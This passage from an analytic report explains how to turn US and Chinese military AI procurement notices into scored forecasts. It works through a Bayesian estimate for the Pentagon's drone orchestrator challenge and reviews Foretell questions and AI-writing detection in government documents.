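The August 2025 notice is still useful. Any office might want translation and document drafting, but flight path analysis suggests a unit that follows aircraft. The Anhui notice names a region and a kind of work. A notice can also indicate the data involved, as when the Defense Intelligence Agency required bidders to handle Top Secret material. A lab's release announcement contains none of this information.

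These Chinese notices are more informative about use than the American agreements of July 2025, even though the United States publishes far more about its defence buying. A single unit wrote each Chinese request for its own work, while the Pentagon's AI office wrote agreements broad enough for every service. For commercial models, analysts should therefore spend more time on small purchases by named units than on large departmental deals.

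The model's name deserves the least weight, because a system requested in March 2025 with R1 in mind could easily run on a later model by the time anyone uses it. It is safer to read "DeepSeek" as "whatever good open-weight model is available when the system is finished".

### Is integration the scarce part?

Some evidence suggests that the model was never the hard part of fielding a capability, and that procurement documents have therefore lost less forecasting value than the dates imply. One American official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, because GenAI.mil had no interface that let other software use it and no access to the official's inbox. This is one person's estimate, but a shortage of good models can't explain the gap, since GenAI.mil already offered several.

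Removing Claude was slow for similar reasons. Scientific American reports that staff had to remove each integration piece by piece, and that a replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it touched a classified system. The Pentagon's AI chief said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Anthropic had waited 18 months for the clearance that let it support classified projects. In the Army, approval for an office network doesn't carry over to equipment in the field.

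Michael's account weakens the argument somewhat. By 10 September, he said, the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", so the change took less than five months from its earliest likely start. That is slow for an office that wants new models within 30 days, but fast for defence software. He had a reason to make the change sound easy, and his remark that users preferred the newer ChatGPT is anecdotal.

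Both sets of facts fit the view that the system around the model, with its users, permissions and links to data, outlasts the model itself. Palantir's platform stayed in place while the model inside it changed. Notices about such systems, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's call for an interface that could switch between models and the Army's questions about AI agents on classified networks, should therefore keep most of their forecasting value. The weakness in this argument is that the Pentagon can also buy integration through existing contracts, as the Army's RFI on agents suggested it might.

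A researcher could test whether integration is the scarce part by comparing military units that have the same models on GenAI.mil. If it is, units with a published contract to connect those models to their own data should start using agents for daily work well before units without one. Nobody appears to have made that comparison yet.

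## Turning documents into a forecast and scoring it

After reading the documents, counting them and allowing for secrecy, an analyst still has to produce a probability that can turn out right or wrong. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and a source that will settle it.
2. Choose a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases.
3. Multiply the conversion rates between the request and fielding.
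4. Work out how much of that probability falls before the deadline.
5. Update on the particular documents.
6. Allow for what is hidden, and widen the range.
7. Look for evidence from outside the procurement system.

One current American example is a prize challenge that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DIU, 2026). It offered up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software to turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Firms had until 25 January to enter.

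### Writing the question

"Will the Pentagon field swarm software?" can't be scored, because people will disagree about "field" and "swarm". This version can be:

*Before 1 January 2029, will an operational US military unit have received, for regular use, software through which one person directs at least five uncrewed vehicles of at least two models from different makers?*

The answer is yes if an official US document, or a named official quoted by DefenseScoop, Breaking Defense or Defense One, confirms it by 31 March 2029, and no otherwise. Use by schools or test units, or in exercises, doesn't count, because the Army called the Skydio drone "fielded" when only a school had it. Software from any programme counts, because projects change names. The number five is arbitrary but has to be fixed in advance.

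The analyst should also check whether the answer is already yes. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that the company Primordial said it had field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators. The test wouldn't count as fielding, but a unit keeping the software afterward might.

An official deadline can be a poor date for a forecast question about fielded AI. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new drone headquarters to reach initial operational capability. The headquarters could probably declare that with staff and offices but no orchestration software, so the date suits a question about the headquarters rather than the software. The memo's nearer deadlines are useful for practice. A forecast about whether the Pentagon will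 send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, as planned, would be settled within weeks.

### Choosing a reference class

One of the Pentagon's other drone contests is an imperfect comparison because it was for aircraft that firms could already build. In September, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the contest's top performers, but planned purchases don't show that any drones were delivered. Major weapons programmes are also a poor comparison for software because they take an average of 132 months to reach users.

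The Defense Innovation Unit's earlier prototype projects are the best comparison, because the same office was buying commercial technology in a similar way. About half of its completed prototypes led to production contracts.

That rate covers projects up to 2023, and the Pentagon buys more AI now. Brookings (2026) counted 254 defence AI contracts in 2022, 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026. Some of the increase may be relabelling, and a rise in contracts doesn't show that a larger share of them reach units, so the example still uses the old rate.

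### From conversion rates to a date

The chance that the challenge ever leads to fielding is a product of three rates:

P(ever fielded) = P(working prototype) × P(production contract, given a prototype) × P(operational unit gets it, given a contract)

Each rate must apply only to projects that passed the previous step. The first rate, 75 per cent, is a judgement. Several firms are competing, but DIU drops any that fail a round of work and can't replace them, because it admitted vendors only before the first round. The task is also hard, since the software has to understand speech in battlefield noise and turn it into sensible orders. The second rate is DIU's 50 per cent. The third, 80 per cent, is also a judgement, and it allows for products that go to schools or into storage. Multiplying the three gives 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 30 per cent.

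The next step needs a lead-time distribution, F(t), the share of eventually fielded systems that arrive within t months of the first notice. Stand-alone software might take one to three years, and the Skydio drone took 41 months from prototype selection. A median of 30 months is a reasonable compromise, with a tenth of systems arriving within 15 months and a tenth taking more than 60. A lognormal curve fits those figures because it makes taking more than twice the median as likely as taking less than half of it.

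The deadline is 35.6 months after the notice, and F(35.6) is 62 per cent. By 5 December 2026, 10.7 months had passed, and F(10.7) is 3 per cent. If nothing has been fielded so far, the forecast is:

P(fielded by deadline) = P(ever) × [F(deadline) − F(now)] ÷ [1 − P(ever) × F(now)]

That gives 18 per cent. The correction for elapsed time is tiny here but can be large for old requests. If five years had passed with nothing fielded, the chance of the system ever arriving would have fallen from 30 to 4 per cent.

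### Updating on the documents

Bayes' rule in odds form handles the details of the case:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | fielded by deadline) ÷ P(evidence | not fielded by deadline)

The odds for a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 18 per cent gives odds of 0.22. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

The forecast should be adjusted only for features that distinguish this notice from ordinary DIU projects, because the 50 per cent rate already reflects the ordinary ones. Here, the distinguishing features are the large prize and officials' promise that firms would work beside operators. Suppose 60 per cent of projects that succeed in time have features like these, compared with 40 per cent of projects that don't succeed in time. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the forecast to 25 per cent.

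The promise of "follow-on contracts" should add almost nothing, because officials can easily make one. GovConWire's *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels* reports that DIU set aside a separate $200 million for follow-on deals in its robot boat contest. A similar sum for the orchestrator would have justified a higher ratio.

News since January is mixed. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes a six-month competition, which should have ended in July. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Pentagon announced it had "advanced" the programme and would publish results when the challenge was complete. The contest was by then about four months late. If half of the projects that succeed in time run this late, and three-quarters of the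 others do, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.

The project has also gained a stronger sponsor. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that over the summer Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems. The manager, Max Strasiser, is also second in command of the team setting up the new headquarters, which could become the software's main user. A ratio of 1.5 seems fair for this evidence. It cancels the effect of the lateness, so the forecast stays at 25 per cent.

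A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Strasiser is quoted in the November announcement and signed the memo about the headquarters, so the two documents should count as one piece of evidence.

The budget gets a likelihood ratio of one, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group seems likely to get $1 billion to $4 billion for fiscal 2027. In April the acting comptroller told reporters, including DefenseScoop, that the group was already testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies. Even $1 billion should cover the software, though units would have fewer drones to direct with it. A long stopgap funding bill could delay a production contract, which is one reason to consider a median longer than 30 months.

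### Other routes and hidden fielding

The question counts software from any programme. The Pentagon's AI office has its Swarm Forge project, special operators want software for 200 drones, and an overview from the U.S. Army (2026) describes plans for common control of its robotic systems. A 15 per cent chance that one of these arrives first, or arrives where the challenge fails, is a guess. If the routes are independent:

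P(any route) = 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.15) = 36 per cent

The true figure is probably a little lower, because the routes depend on some of the same money and technology.

Special operators might get such software first and keep quiet about it. If there is an 85 per cent chance that fielding would be publicly confirmed in time, the forecast for the question is 0.36 × 0.85, or 31 per cent. The forecast for fielding itself, confirmed or not, is still 36 per cent.

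The next table shows how far each uncertain input can move the 31 per cent forecast when the others stay the same.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype to production contract | 30% | 50% | 70% | 24–37% |
| Median delay | 41 months | 30 months | 24 months | 25–34% |
| Combined ratio from the documents | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 23–41% |
| Chance of another route | 5% | 15% | 30% | 24–40% |
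| Chance of public confirmation | 70% | 85% | 95% | 25–34% |

Setting every input to its low value gives 7 per cent, and setting them all to their high values gives 66 per cent. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so a range of about 15 to 50 per cent seems fair. The two rows with the widest ranges are based on judgement, so a forecaster with a spare day should research the Army's and special operators' projects rather than refine the delay curve.

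Moving the deadline to 1 October 2027, and cutting the chance of another route to 5 per cent to match, lowers the forecast to 12 per cent. If the Pentagon signed a production contract this winter, the first two conversion rates would rise to 100 per cent, and the document ratios would no longer apply, since they mostly concerned the chance of reaching such a contract. The forecast would rise only to about 48 per cent, because the software would still have to reach an operational unit in about two years.

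### Checks from outside the procurement system

Evidence from people who didn't write the procurement documents can confirm or undermine a reading of them.

According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), US agencies have to publish inventories of their AI use cases, but the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security uses are exempt. Audits have also found the inventories incomplete or inaccurate. The inventories are useless for the drone question but could help with a civilian buyer, such as the immigration agency that wanted automated vetting.

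A contractor that advertises for someone to train users of a named product at a named base probably expects to deliver it soon, though a firm can advertise before it has won the contract. General counts of AI jobs are much less useful because they mostly reflect civilian employers.

Exercises show whether something works outside a laboratory, but not whether a unit will keep it. A Department of Defense article describes the Army testing an autonomous vehicle from Overland AI at the 2025 exercise Agile Spirit, while the Army was evaluating several suppliers for possible contracts. A forecaster should find out whether soldiers or company staff ran the equipment, and whether the unit kept it afterwards.

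Vendors listed on US stock exchanges must report their results every quarter. Their executives can face legal trouble for misleading investors, so a statement in these reports that a product is in service is better evidence than a press release. But the reports may omit small contracts, and many drone software firms are private and don't publish any.

**Traces of AI in published text.** Atkinson and O'Bryan ran more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing. They used documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, as a baseline, and collected newer ones up to April 2026. The detector flagged almost none of the 2021 text, but by 2026 it flagged an average of 7 per cent of the text in the Chinese documents and 5 per cent in the American ones. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of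 AI writing.

The highest-scoring American sources were the Army journal *Military Review* (10 per cent) and DARPA's news pages (8 per cent), while Pangram flagged nothing in White House science office releases or AI-related regulatory documents. In China, the highest scores were for the internet regulator (13 per cent) and the science ministry (11 per cent). The margins of error for the national averages overlap almost completely, so the study gives no reason to think that either government uses AI more than the other. Detectors can also be fooled, and independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is limited.

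The method can show that someone involved in writing a document used a language model, but that person may have been an outside author or a press officer. It is therefore a limited check on a forecast that a ministry will adopt chatbots, and it can't test forecasts about drone software. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running it monthly on a fixed set of sources to decide where to look more closely, which is a sensible use.

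### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. The 31 per cent forecast scores 0.10 if the answer is no and 0.48 if it is yes. A 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25. Some forecasting sites add up the errors for both answers, which doubles every score. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

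A single score depends mostly on luck, so forecasters should average many. To test whether reading the documents helps, they can record two forecasts for each question, one based only on conversion rates and delays and one made after reading the particular notice and budget line. In this example, the two forecasts for the challenge itself are 18 and 25 per cent. If the second set doesn't score better over time, reading the details didn't improve the forecasts.

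Testing whether the documents improve forecasts may take a long time. If they move a typical forecast from 18 to 25 per cent, and the true probability is 25 per cent, the Brier score improves by an average of (0.25 − 0.18)², or about 0.005 per question. About 600 settled questions would be needed for that gain to be twice its standard error. If they move a forecast from 20 to 50 per cent, and the true probability is 50 per cent, about 45 questions would be enough. It makes sense to start with the documents that should matter most, such as production budget lines, and with questions that will be settled within a year.

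### Forecasting questions already asked

CSET ran a public forecasting site called Foretell, whose questions are now in a RAND archive. The idea was to link large policy questions to trends that people could forecast (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020).

Several of the questions used defence spending data. For July to September 2020, the crowd's average forecast of Pentagon spending on AI research grants was $94.6 million, and the actual figure was $41.3 million, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021). The crowd did much better on American job advertisements that required machine-learning skills. In the CSET Foretell data, its median forecast for the same three months was 37,271 and the actual number was 39,364, an error of about 5 per cent. Grant spending probably changes less smoothly than the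 number of job advertisements.

The result of a forecasting question can depend on its data source. *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020) counted a grant if its abstract mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and took its figures from a commercial database. On 20 June 2020, that database covered grants only up to 27 May and showed $7.1 million for the year so far. A companion question on AI research contracts covered the second half of 2020 and drew 83 forecasters. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive, it was settled on 26 April 2021, almost four months after the period ended. Questions about contract data should allow at least that long for settlement.

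The Foretell question most relevant to fielding was about how many DIU projects would move from prototype to wider military use. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) compared the crowd's forecasts with those of 17 people from the Pentagon, industry and research who had a professional interest in the subject. DIU had 11 such transitions in 2020. The experts expected an average of 14.8 in 2023, and the crowd expected 19.6. The crowd's forecast was lower than the experts' for the value of Pentagon contracts with five big technology companies, at $1.4 billion a year by mid-2024 against $1.6 billion. Neither forecast identified which capability would reach a unit, but both could be checked against published data.

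### Using AI to do the forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters. In 2025 the professionals were still well ahead, but AI models have improved a great deal since then.

A useful test of the documents would need forecasts for hundreds of notices. A model would make it practical to write and update that many, even if it forecast less well than the best people. An analyst could also have the same model make each forecast twice, with and without the notice, which would be hard for a person who had read it. People should still check the settlement rules and the conversion rates, because a model that starts from a bad rate will repeat the mistake across every notice.

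Skill in such tournaments may not carry over to questions about fielding, which can take years to settle and have few measured base rates. Testing a model on old notices would be quicker but misleading, because the model may have learned from its training data that Maven succeeded and Future Combat Systems failed. It is safer to test the model on notices published after its training ended, record each forecast with its date, and wait for the outcomes.
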